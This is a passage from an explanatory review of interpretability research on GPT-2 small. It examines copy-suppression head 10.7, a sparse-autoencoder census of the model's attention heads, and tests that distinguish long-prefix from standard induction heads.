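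McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the ablation is specific to copy suppression by applying it to every head in layers 9 to 11. If it is specific, it should remove most of the effect of other kinds of head. Head 10.7 kept more of its effect than any other head, but many others also kept more than half of theirs under the QK and OV ablations. For the QK part, this is probably because other late heads also attend to likely next tokens. A name mover that attends to "Mary" and copies it would satisfy the same filter as a head that attends to "Mary" and suppresses it.

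The 95.2% for the QK part is therefore weak evidence for suppression in particular, and the 76.9% is less impressive when compared with the scores of heads with other labels than with zero. The evidence that head 10.7 suppresses predictions, and doesn't just attend to them, comes from the negative diagonal of its OV table and the words it suppresses in real text, neither of which depends on the ablation score.

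### Related word forms

The head often lowers the logit of a related word even more than that of the word it attends to. Among the pairs of positions that McDougall and colleagues collected from OpenWebText, 42% had the attended token among the ten most suppressed but not in first place. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one. They used fixed rules to decide what counted as a variant:

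| Relation | Attended token | Suppressed token |
|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural | "prisons" | "prison" |
| Leading space | "VR" without a space | "VR" with a space |
| Way of splitting a word into tokens | "keley" | "Berkeley" |
| Shared root, and capital letter | "Wrap" | "wrapping" |

In the first example, the model is predicting the token after "the biggest private" in a text about America's private prisons. The head attends to the earlier "prisons" and suppresses the prediction "prison", which is wrong because the correct next token is a dash.

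Similar words have similar unembedding vectors, so a push against "prisons" also lowers "prison" somewhat. The average cosine similarity between the attended and the most suppressed tokens was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 0.52, a push directly against one lowers the other's logit by about half as much. This overlap can't easily explain why the variant would be suppressed more than the original. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the head's output targets the whole family of word forms, and suggested "semantic copy suppression" as a better description. "Semantic" is broader than what they tested, since their rules cover spelling, inflection and tokenisation but not synonyms.

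The refinement also helps explain the ablation results. The OV part keeps only the component along the attended token's own unembedding vector, so it removes any extra suppression of variants. This probably accounts for some of the 18.9 points it loses, though the researchers don't report how many.

They reached the refined label without a sparse autoencoder. According to the blog post, they built a version of the ablation, ran it on web text, and looked for places where it failed even though the head was plainly suppressing a copy. They then worked out what the ablation had missed, adjusted it, and repeated the process. They identified the role of semantic similarity by studying these failures. Researchers can thus use circuit analysis to revise its labels when they have a quantitative test and read the individual cases that fail it.

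### One label for two tasks

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever copied token the model predicts, we can explain its behaviour in the name-completion task without a rule about names. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence. One layer later, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the model now predicts it, and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the top prediction. The head looks harmful in this task because the copied name is always the right answer, but in ordinary text a copied word is often wrong.

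If this explanation is right, the negative heads should lose their preference for attending to "Mary" when the name movers stop writing it, which the label "negative name mover" does not imply. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with the contribution from a sentence about three unrelated people. Head 10.7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and for head 11.10 the difference was only 0.0006. This is good causal evidence that the negative heads' attention in the task depends on what the name movers predict.

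Anti-induction has a similar explanation. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, a copy-suppression head in a later layer would attend to the token that the induction heads predict and lower its logit. Earlier heads have already searched for the matching passage, and the later head uses only their result. Both kinds of head can therefore have the same attention pattern on repeated sequences for different reasons, and only the sign of what they write distinguishes them.

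McDougall and colleagues tested this idea by computing two scores for many heads across several model families. The anti-induction score measures how much a head's direct effect lowers the correct token on repeated random sequences. The copy-suppression score measures how much it lowers the correct name in the name-completion task. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, and in the first version of the paper they note that head 10.7 ranked highest on both.

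This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the test with the name movers. A correlation among heads that already show both behaviours doesn't establish that one mechanism produces both, and the researchers didn't report removing the induction heads to see whether anti-induction stopped. When they measured copy suppression on web text rather than names, they found heads that showed only one of the behaviours. The general label suits head 10.7 well, but it would be risky to apply it to any head that scores high on anti-induction alone.

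The detailed weight results concern head 10.7, and the blog post claims copy suppression in head 11.10 only "to a lesser extent". In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the two heads that stood out most clearly on the QK test were among the three that had the strongest negative effect on predicting the correct name. In Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, some heads suppress copies in ordinary text, but each has a much smaller effect, and the heads do not divide into positive and negative on the name-completion task. The paper's title changed in a way consistent with this wider search, from an account of "an attention head" in the 2023 version to an account of "a motif" in attention heads in the version published in 2024.

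### Self-repair and calibration

Copy suppression also explains part of an odd result from Wang and colleagues. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The negative heads reduced the difference less than before, and head 10.7 even began to increase it. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Copy suppression would produce it automatically, because a head that suppresses a predicted name has less to suppress once nothing predicts that name. Having nothing to suppress should only bring the head's effect to zero, though, so the shift to a positive effect suggests that head 10.7 then suppressed the wrong name more than the correct one.

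McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the removal, and compared that with the total change. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from the backup name movers, which work differently. The name movers' output normally keeps the backup heads from attending to the correct name, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it.

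The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a prediction, less of it remains in the residual stream, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more, and a simple ablation understates head 10.7's contribution.

Measurements of calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, give some support to Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. Most heads make the model more confident, but head 10.7 reduces its confidence, and does so more than any other head. Removing this head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

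Training may have produced the head because it improves calibration, or better calibration may only be a by-product of suppressing bad copies. McDougall and colleagues leave this open and add a third possibility. Such heads may first form to counter the tendency of models with tied embeddings to predict the current token again. That can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy-suppression heads also appear in models without tied embeddings. The head's neglect of function words fits all three proposals. The researchers suggest tracking such heads through training to see whether they appear when copying does and which tokens they suppress first.

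## How sparse features of attention output are used to label a head

Circuit analysis usually begins with one head or one task. McDougall and colleagues, for example, devoted a paper to head 10.7, one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. This approach works poorly for polysemantic heads and for tasks that several heads share. The method of Kissane and colleagues covers all 144 heads. They train a dictionary on attention outputs from ordinary web text, without first choosing a head or a task, and then work out which heads write each feature.

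They recommend this labeling method mainly as a research tool. Researchers can use the features to form a hypothesis about what a head does, then test it with experiments that don't use the dictionary. The method takes little compute, since each dictionary for GPT-2 small took one night to train on a single GPU.

### One dictionary for each layer

Kissane and colleagues train one autoencoder on the joined z vectors of all the heads in a layer, rather than a separate one on each head's z vector of 64 numbers, so that the dictionary can contain features that combine the outputs of several heads. For example, if three heads each write part of a signal that the text is inside a question, a joint dictionary can represent the signal as one feature, whereas separate dictionaries would contain three partial features with nothing to show that they belong together.

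In a small two-layer model, the researchers found a feature that three heads may write jointly. It is active in questions that start with "Which", and each head accounts for more than 10% of it. All three mostly move information from the word "Which", but their attention patterns differ somewhat. On a text with two such words, one head attended mostly to the more recent one and another attended about equally to both. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, an earlier blog post on this model by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), left open whether the heads jointly write one feature or the dictionary has merged several similar ones. Joint training risks such merging because the autoencoder can use fewer active features by combining signals that usually occur together.

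Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, instead gave every head in GPT-2 small its own autoencoder, while keeping most of the training setup. Each feature then belongs to one head, so they don't need to estimate which head writes it. This suits their aim of explaining heads one at a time, but it rules out finding a feature that several heads share.

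The other decision was to train on z rather than on the layer's final output. In the joined z vector, the first 64 numbers come from head 0, the next 64 from head 1, and so on, so each part of a feature can be matched to a head. This is no longer possible after the output matrix adds the contributions of all 12 heads into the same 768 numbers. Kissane and colleagues expect to find the same features either way, because the output matrix is a linear map.

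That expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed. Training minimises the error in z, but the output matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a small error in z can become a large one in what the layer writes. The distortion is considerable in the models studied in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which include GPT-2. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread, was about 60% of the maximum for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs. The output matrix caused much of the compression in attention outputs.

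### Weight-based head attribution

The direction of a feature in the joint dictionary has 768 numbers, which divide into 12 slices of 64, one for each head. If a slice contains only zeros, the feature doesn't rebuild any part of that head's output. Kissane and colleagues therefore use the length of a slice as a proxy for how strongly the head writes the feature. With d(i, k) for the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, the score is

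h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer. The scores of one feature add up to 1.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a layer that has only three heads, each with a z vector of two numbers. A feature's direction then has six numbers:

| Head | Slice of the feature | Length | Score |
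|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.80 | 49% |
| B | (0.48, 0) | 0.48 | 29% |
| C | (0, −0.36) | 0.36 | 22% |

The lengths add up to 1.64, so head A's score is 0.80 / 1.64, or 49%. The score measures only size, so head C's negative entry counts as much as a positive one of the same size.

These scores understate how much one head dominates. If the formula used squared lengths, head A would get 64%. In a real layer of 12 heads, if a feature scores 50% for one head and equally for the other 11, that head has 92% of the feature's squared length. A score of 50% is therefore high, and equal shares would give each head about 8%.

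The calculation uses only the dictionary's weights, not text, so the researchers can rank every feature in a layer by its score for a given head almost instantly. For the same reason, the score does not measure how often a feature is active.

### Direct feature attribution

Direct feature attribution (DFA) starts from a feature's activation on a particular text. The autoencoder computes this activation from a second set of weights, the encoder weights, which also divide into one slice per head. Leaving out the bias, and before the step that sets negative results to zero, the activation of feature i is

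fᵢ = Σₖ w(i, k) · z(k)

where w(i, k) is the encoder slice for head k and z(k) is that head's output. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one head.

In the made-up layer, the terms for heads A, B and C might be 1.5, 0.4 and −0.1 on one text, which gives an activation of 1.8. On another text they might be 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3. Head A has the highest weight-based score in both cases, but head B contributes most of the activation on the second text.

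*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* divides a feature's value among the heads before the step that removes negative values. The researchers explained this to a reader who objected that the step isn't linear, so the activation might not divide neatly among the heads. They replied that the value before the step equals the activation whenever the feature is active. The division is therefore valid for the texts they examine, because the features are active there.

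Each head's output is in turn a weighted average of value vectors from earlier positions, so DFA can also trace a contribution to the token it came from. The contribution that head k carries from position j to position t is

aₖ(t, j) · [w(i, k) · vₖ(j)]

with aₖ for the head's attention weights and vₖ for its value vectors. For the feature that promotes "17" after "aged 16 to", the largest contribution comes from "16". Like the analysis of Elhage and colleagues, the calculation takes the attention weights as given and doesn't explain them.

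To summarise a feature over many texts, the researchers square each head's contributions, add up the squares over all tokens, and divide by the total for all heads combined. They call this share the fraction of variance explained, although it does not measure how well a prediction matches an outcome. Because the contributions are squared before they are added, two heads that always cancelled each other out would both receive a large share.

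The two kinds of attribution usually agree. An exception is the "Which" feature, where one head had a large contribution according to DFA but only a small share of the feature's direction. The researchers called this an anomaly that they didn't fully understand. It possibly arises because DFA depends on the encoder weights and the weight-based score on the decoder weights, and training doesn't require the two to match. For GPT-2 small, the researchers compared the two rankings on a few heads and found them correlated in most cases, though less so for head 8.5. They used the weight-based score because it takes less compute, but they recommend the variance figure for repeating the work.

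### A feature for "board"

The most detailed check of a single feature comes from the same two-layer model, which has MLPs, unlike the two-layer model of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The feature seemed to mean that "board" comes next by induction. For example, it should be active at the second "chalk" in a text that contains "chalkboard" and later "chalk" again. Most of the feature's weight was in the slice for head 1.6. That head attends as an induction head should on repeated random tokens, and it also appears as one in Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* scores for about 40 open models.

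To test the label, the researchers wrote a simple program that marks the places in a text where a token recurs after "board" followed it earlier. They then compared these places with the feature's activations:

- **Specificity.** Strong activations fell very largely on marked places. Many weak ones did not. Some of these turned out to be approximate repeats that the program had missed. The researchers suspect that others arise because the dictionary, with about 16,000 features, is too small for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so that missing features show up as mixtures of the ones it has.
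- **Sensitivity.** In a million tokens, there were 68 marked places where the feature was inactive. The researchers read all of them and judged that "board" was plainly not the right prediction there, often because a stronger repeat pointed to another token.

The 68 cases are weaker evidence against the label than they seem, because the feature describes the head's output. If the head attends to a different continuation, it doesn't copy "board", and the feature should stay off even though the pattern is present. However, calculating a miss rate would also require the number of places where the feature should have been active. The correlation between the feature's activation and the program's marks was 0.50. This is moderate, but a perfect correlation was unlikely because the activation varies in strength while a mark is either present or absent.

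The researchers also tested two rival labels. If the feature were a general induction feature, it would be active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it was active only where "board" came next. If it only indicated that the model predicts "board", it would be active after a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk". It was inactive there, but became active when the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. These tests support the label better than the correlation does, because each one distinguishes it from a rival explanation.

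The feature's effect on the output fits too. It raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other token in the vocabulary. When the researchers ablated the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. The feature can affect the prediction directly or through the MLP that follows, and the direct route mattered more. The share was 84% when they cut only the direct route and 55% when they cut only the route through the MLP.

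DFA then traced the feature to head 1.6, which accounted for 94% of the squared contributions over 10 million tokens. Most of what the head contributed came from earlier "board" tokens, rising to more than 99.9% for activations above 5. The researchers also swapped activations between an intact and a corrupted text and found that the feature depended on a previous-token head in the first layer. Their analysis started from a feature and led to the same two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had worked out from weights.

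To check whether the "board" feature was an isolated case, the researchers tested all 586 features with a weight-based score of at least 0.6 for head 1.6 for the same behavior. A feature passed if, in more than 60% of cases, it was inactive before the first occurrence of the token it promotes most and active at later repeats. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features with little weight in head 1.6. Ablating the head turned off 443 of the 450.

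This is the best evidence that a weight-based score contains information about what a head does. In a similar test on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, 117 of the 158 features with at least half their score in head 6.9 behaved like induction features, and none of the randomly chosen low-scoring features did. In both models, roughly a quarter of the high-scoring features failed the test, so a high score alone isn't enough to label a feature.

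### The quality of the GPT-2 small dictionaries

A feature can be easy to understand and still belong to a dictionary that leaves out much of what the layer does. Kissane and colleagues check for this by replacing the layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how much the loss rises. They compare the rise with the damage from zero ablation:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zero ablation − original loss)

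As a made-up example, if the original loss is 3.00 and zero ablation raises it to 3.40, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.06 recovers 85%. The figures for the layers that matter most here are:

| Layer | Average active features | Loss recovered | Features rated interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
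| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 43.9–80.1% |

Each dictionary contains 24,576 features, except those for layers 5 and 7, which have twice as many. On a typical token, fewer than one feature in a thousand is active, and these few recover most of the loss. That is a real achievement, but the percentages are high partly because the baseline is zero ablation, which the researchers acknowledge is harsh. A milder baseline would give lower scores for the same reconstruction. The figures are hard to compare across layers, because removing one layer may do much more damage than removing another. An average over web text can also hide failures on a particular task, and the later layers' dictionaries perform noticeably worse on name completion.

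Two of the researchers together judged whether features were interpretable, using 30 randomly chosen features per layer. For each feature, they read the 20 texts where it was most active and a sample of texts where it was less active. They also looked at the tokens it promotes and its attributions. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern throughout.

With 30 features per layer, the uncertainty is large. In layer 10, 24 of the 30 passed, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to more than 90%. The intervals for layers 10 and 11 overlap so much that the 17-point difference between them may be due to chance. The average over all 12 layers, 80%, is less uncertain because it is based on 360 features. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the raters, who worked together, so there is no measure of how often two people would disagree.

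The raters also excluded dead features, which were not active on any of 100,000 inputs. Including them would lower the percentages. Dead features are a particular problem for attention outputs, and Wang, Ge and colleagues traced much of this problem to the outputs' low effective rank. Training starts with features that point in random directions, many of which the outputs hardly use. In a dictionary of a million features for Llama 3.1 8B, 87% were dead. Starting the features within the directions that the outputs do use, and changing the optimiser, reduced this to below 1%. The GPT-2 small dictionaries predate this remedy, and their training instead periodically reset features that were almost never active.

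### The census of 144 heads

To label the heads of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest weight-based scores for each head. Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the colleagues, read these features for all 144 heads and noted which features belonged together. He labelled a head an induction head if most of its features resembled the one for "board".

The results included several heads that circuit analysis had already labelled. Writing as robertzk (2024), in *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs*, he lists these matches:

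| Earlier label | Heads with matching features |
|---|---|
| Induction | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
| Previous token | 4.11 |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 |
| Successor (continues a series such as 15, 16, 17) | 9.1 |
| Copy suppression | 10.7 |

For some heads, most or all of the features fit the label, as with head 4.11 (all ten) and head 3.0 (eight of ten). According to the post, the annotator mostly didn't know beforehand which heads other researchers had studied. This partly addresses the concern that the team found the labels it expected.

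The check was only partly blind, however. The researchers knew which kinds of behaviour to look for, and they acknowledge that this made familiar feature families easier to spot. An annotator who knows what induction looks like, but not that head 6.9 does it, can match the head to a label without bias but may still overlook a behaviour that has no name. The list also contains only successes. It omits head 2.2, the other previous-token head in the name-completion circuit, and the researchers mention that some heads in that circuit had no features reflecting their role there. They suggest that these roles may not be the heads' main functions, which is plausible because the dictionary learns from general web text.

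The census also produced labels that circuit analysis had not. Krzyzanowski counted 39 heads with groups of features unlike those of any head in earlier layers. Head 8.1, for example, seems to copy prepositions. In all ten of its features, DFA points to an earlier preposition such as "with" or "from", and the feature promotes the same preposition. Heads in the first four layers mostly have features for single tokens and short phrases, while those in the middle layers have more abstract ones, such as phrases that introduce a reason. To find these patterns by circuit analysis, someone would first have had to think of a suitable task for each head. But the new labels are less secure, because for most of them nobody has done the ablations and weight analysis that McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

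### What ten features can miss

Ten features are a small sample of a head's output. If the 24,576 features of a typical layer were divided equally among its heads, each would have about 2,000. The sample also isn't random, because the ranking favours features whose weight is almost entirely in one head, regardless of how often they are active. A head's output could consist mostly of a few common features shared with other heads, yet its label could be based on ten rare ones. For some heads, even the highest-ranked features score low. The label for head 1.8, which appears to track the broader context, is based on features with very little weight in that head.

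Kissane and colleagues therefore take unrelated features among a head's top ten as evidence that the head has more than one job, but they do not conclude from ten similar features that it has only one. The top ten were alike for 14 heads, which may still do other things that appear only in lower-ranked features.

The labels also depend on people reading texts in which a feature is active. Friedman and colleagues argue that this is subjective and can miss part of what controls a feature. Their example is a feature that promotes "English" when a text mentions a Canadian city and then the word "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. Someone who reads only the texts where the feature is most active may never notice the exception. Krzyzanowski's dashboards did include weaker activations, but not texts where a feature was inactive.

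The census labels each head using features that belong mainly to that head, so its labels leave out behaviour that depends on several heads working together. Kissane and colleagues trained the dictionary on the joined vector so that it could represent such behaviour, and the "Which" feature suggests that it can.

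## Whether the induction heads of GPT-2 small are all of one kind

Circuit analysis and dictionary learning both identify head 6.9 as an induction head. Wang and colleagues based the label on the head's role in name completion and its high score on repeated random tokens. In the census of all 144 heads, Krzyzanowski reached the same label by reading features learned from ordinary web text. The ten features with the highest weight-based scores for head 6.9 were all induction features.

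Like the "board" feature in the two-layer model, each of these features is specific to a particular token. Kissane and colleagues list such features for "F" in layer 5, "M" in layer 6 and "al-" in layer 7.

The behavioural test for induction features covered more of the head's output, and 117 of the 158 features attributed mainly to head 6.9 passed it. Layer 6 suits this test because it has only one well-known induction head, which is therefore the obvious source of any induction feature there.

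The 41 features that failed may still be related to induction. The test checks whether a feature is active whenever a pair of tokens recurs, so a single matching token should be enough to activate it. A feature that activates only on longer matches would be inactive in many of these cases and could fail.

### Two features for the same hyphen

Layer 5 has two heads, 5.1 and 5.5, that do well on the usual induction test. Kissane and colleagues examined the top ten features of each and noticed that head 5.1's features were active after longer matches than head 5.5's.

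They could see this because direct feature attribution (DFA) identifies the position a feature's activation comes from. Suppose a feature is active at position i and its largest contribution comes from position j. If the head is doing induction, the token at i is the same as the token just before j. The researchers compared the tokens further back as well. The prefix length is the largest n for which

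t(i − m) = t(j − 1 − m) for every m from 0 to n − 1

where t(i) is the token at position i. They call a match of two or more tokens long-prefix induction.

Two features in the layer-5 dictionary make the difference easy to see, because both of them predict a hyphen:

| | L5.F19293 | L5.F35744 |
|---|---|---|
| Main head | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Match in the strongest example | Four tokens: a full stop, a quotation mark, "Stop" and "victim" | One token: "center" |
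| Other top examples | All long matches | Almost all single-token matches |

A feature's strongest examples are not typical of all the texts where it is active. The strongest examples for head 5.5's feature are mostly single-token matches, which is evidence against the possibility that a long match might make any induction feature more active.

The dictionary contains two hyphen features, which is weak evidence that the heads behave differently. Training penalises the total activation of the features, so if both heads always copied the hyphen on the same occasions, one feature with weight in both heads' slices would have incurred a lower penalty. The evidence is weak because training doesn't always find the solution with the lower penalty.

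### Four checks without the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues then tested the difference in four ways, none of which used a sparse autoencoder.

For the first check, they generated sequences of random tokens with controlled prefix lengths. Suppose a sequence contains the tokens K R M Q, and induction should predict Q. If the sequence ends in X M, only one token matches. If it ends in R M, two match, and if it ends in K R M, three do. The induction score is again the average attention on Q.

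Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a single matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with a single token and higher with longer matches. The standard test can't show this difference because it uses a repeated sequence, where every position has a long match after the first few repeated tokens.

The induction score measures only attention, so the second check measured the heads' output. As the match grew from one token to two or more, head 5.1's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token rose sharply, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. An experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) suggests that checking the output is worthwhile. In a search for the training examples that promote induction heads, a measure based only on attention did worse than one that covered the whole head.

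The third check used a random sample of ordinary training text. The researchers selected positions where a head placed more than 0.3 of its attention on some token other than the start-of-text marker, and counted how many of the preceding tokens matched. Most of head 5.1's strong attention went to long matches, while most of head 5.5's went to single-token matches. Other thresholds gave generally similar results.

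Finally, they took real examples of long-prefix induction, where a text has the form A B C … A B and C should come next. They replaced an A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

| Check | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, one-token match | Below 0.3 | About 0.7 |
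| Induction score on random tokens, longer match | Above 0.7 | Higher than with one token |
| Direct effect on the correct logit as the match lengthens | Rises sharply | Roughly constant |
| Strong attention in web text | Mostly long matches | Mostly single-token matches |
| Induction score after the long match is spoiled | 0.05 (0.55 before) | 0.43 |

The last check is the most convincing because it changes only one token of a real text. A random token mid-sentence could disturb a head for reasons unrelated to matching, but head 5.5 still placed an average of 0.43 of its attention on the expected token on the same kind of damaged text. This makes it hard to attribute the collapse of head 5.1's score to general disruption.

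The size of the effect depends on the text. Head 5.1 gave single-token matches much less attention in the damaged web text than one might expect from the first check. This may be because ordinary text contains more positions that compete for the head's attention, including partial matches elsewhere.

The results support the label "long-prefix" for head 5.1 better than "short-prefix" for head 5.5. Head 5.5 attends mostly to single-token matches in web text, but these are probably much more common there than longer matches, and the head's score doesn't fall when the match gets longer. Kissane and colleagues call this head both "short prefix induction" and "standard induction". The second term is more accurate because the head responds to both short and long matches.

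The four checks show that the two heads respond to different amounts of matching text. They don't show that the model needs both, because none of them removes a head and measures how much worse the model predicts.

### What the dictionary added

The four checks established the hypothesis that came from the dictionary. Without these checks, the claim would have depended on how people who were looking for patterns interpreted 20 features.

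Researchers could also have found the difference without a dictionary, by measuring induction scores at different prefix lengths. This requires only random tokens and attention weights, which they had used to study induction heads for years. Measuring all 144 heads this way would very likely have singled out head 5.1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found that matches of up to three tokens helped to explain a pair of induction heads in a smaller model.

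Kissane and Krzyzanowski say they didn't know about that finding when they examined the features. The dictionary therefore helped them notice which property of the text to vary, when they could have varied the distance between the two occurrences, the frequency of the token or many other things. This is a useful but modest contribution, and we can't judge from one success how often such hypotheses hold up. The results were messier when the researchers tried to test the apparent behaviour of some other heads on web text. Their initial labels were often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that continued only series of whole numbers.

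A systematic test of prefix length would also have covered heads that the case study left out. Kissane and colleagues report the four checks only for heads 5.1 and 5.5, so we can't tell from their results whether head 6.9 behaves more like 5.1 or 5.5. They also ran the random-token test on GPT-2 medium and saw signs of both behaviours, which makes it less likely that head 5.1's behaviour is peculiar to GPT-2 small.

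### Two kinds of head, or one kind with different settings

A single procedure with different settings could produce the results for both head 5.1 and head 5.5, although the abrupt rise in head 5.1's score might suggest that it follows a different procedure, with a rule that at least two tokens must match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer circuit that weights every earlier position by how much of the preceding text matches.

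In this circuit, several heads in the first layer each copy the token from a fixed distance back. A single head in the second layer can then compare the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. Its attention follows the rule

a(i, j) is proportional to exp( Σ βᵣ ), summed over the places r that match

where r = 1 is the current token, r = 2 is the token before it, and so on. The number βᵣ sets how much a match at that place counts. If these numbers are very large, only complete matches receive noticeable attention. At moderate values, partial matches receive some too.

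A made-up example shows how this could produce the scores of heads 5.1 and 5.5. Suppose there are 100 earlier positions. One of them matches, and the other 99 don't match at all, so each of those has a weight of exp(0) = 1. If every matching token adds 3.5 to the exponent, the matching position has a weight of about 33 with one matching token and about 1,097 with two:

| Amount added per matching token | Attention with one match | Attention with two matches |
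|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 33 / (33 + 99) = 25% | 1,097 / (1,097 + 99) = 92% |
| 5.5 | 245 / (245 + 99) = 71% | More than 99% |

The first row looks like a head that specialises in long matches and the second like a standard induction head, but both follow the same rule. The example shows that a sharp rise in attention can come from the softmax, without any rule that requires two matching tokens. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small works this way, since the values 3.5 and 5.5 were chosen to resemble the measured scores.

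D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the circuit is possible and find the predicted attention patterns in transformers trained on Markov chains, which are artificial sequences where the next token depends only on the last few. They also explain that partial matches are useful because long matches, though informative, are rare. Older statistical language models dealt with this by mixing estimates from long and short contexts. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 might have a similar effect together if a short match makes one of them promote a token and a long match makes both promote it, but nobody has tested this by ablating them.

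Measurements on a larger model also suggest a difference of degree. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. In 107 heads, a single matching token raised attention at least threefold. As the match lengthened, attention grew by a factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and fell in one. The heads therefore showed no sign of splitting into two groups of similar size, one sensitive to match length and the other not.

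This result doesn't rule out a distinct group of long-prefix heads, because Oskin selected heads that already responded strongly to a single token. A head like 5.1, which gives little attention to single-token matches in ordinary text, might not have been among the 107. Match length also doesn't fully determine what a head attends to. Oskin compared a smaller group of heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, with a simple program that always picked the occurrence with the longest match, and the two agreed only about half the time.

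If heads 5.1 and 5.5 use different procedures, the difference might show in how they connect to earlier heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measures how strongly the output matrix of each earlier head overlaps with the QK circuit of an induction head. The previous-token head 4.11 ranks first of 60 earlier heads for both 5.1 and 5.5, and first of 72 for head 6.9, so the three heads appear to share their main source of information about the previous token.

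The ranking leaves open whether the heads are of one kind, because matching two tokens requires more information than matching one. The key must also reflect the token two places back, and the query must reflect the token before the current one. Both heads could score the same on a measure of the strongest connection even if only head 5.1 made much use of these additional inputs. Wang and colleagues found no significant effects on the queries of induction heads, but they looked in the name-completion task, where long matches are rare. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so only the name itself matches. The scarcity of long matches may also explain why their circuit includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1.

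### Looser uses of the label

Whether all induction heads are of one kind also depends on which heads count as induction heads. Wang and colleagues named four in their circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies five in GPT-2 by their behaviour. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) finds 16 in layers 5 to 11 using repeated random sequences. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives three to six for a GPT-2 model of the same size, depending on the threshold.

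These counts conflict less than they seem to, because induction scores vary continuously and any count depends on a cut-off. The group of 16 may also include anti-induction heads, which are indistinguishable from induction heads in a test based on attention alone.

The dictionary census has a similar problem in the later layers. Beyond heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, Kissane and colleagues use the word "induction" for four more heads, with varying degrees of confidence:

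| Head | Description in the census |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | Non-standard induction |
| 7.10 | Induction head |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.10 | Completion of capital letters with some context tracking, possibly non-standard induction |

The census doesn't define "non-standard". The term could mean an approximate match, an unusually long match or copying that only resembles induction. Head 9.9 is also one of the name movers in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so its induction features may reflect a more general tendency to copy. Of these four labels, only the one for head 7.10 amounts to the same simple claim as the label for head 6.9. None of the four has evidence comparable to the checks on heads 5.1 and 5.5, so they are best read as suggestions for further tests.

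The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the known induction heads in layers 5 and 6 the census recovered. The text reports that the features identified two of the three, but the table of notable heads lists all three (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9). Kissane and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The annotator may have missed head 5.1 at first and added it after the case study, when its label was already known.

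If so, head 5.1 would be weaker evidence that someone can identify an induction head from its features without already knowing the answer. The four checks would be unaffected, because they don't depend on how the head was chosen. Heads 5.8 and 5.9, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy" induction heads, are not in either version of the count and are not among the notable heads.

### Divisions by what a head copies

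*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides induction heads into those that copy one token at a time and those that copy whole words. It covers four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their test for word-copying heads uses a word that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a string of random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens and "w" again. The researchers record a head's output at the last random token before the second "w". They insert this output into a prompt with a different first half, where there is nothing to copy, and measure whether "ax" becomes more probable after "w".

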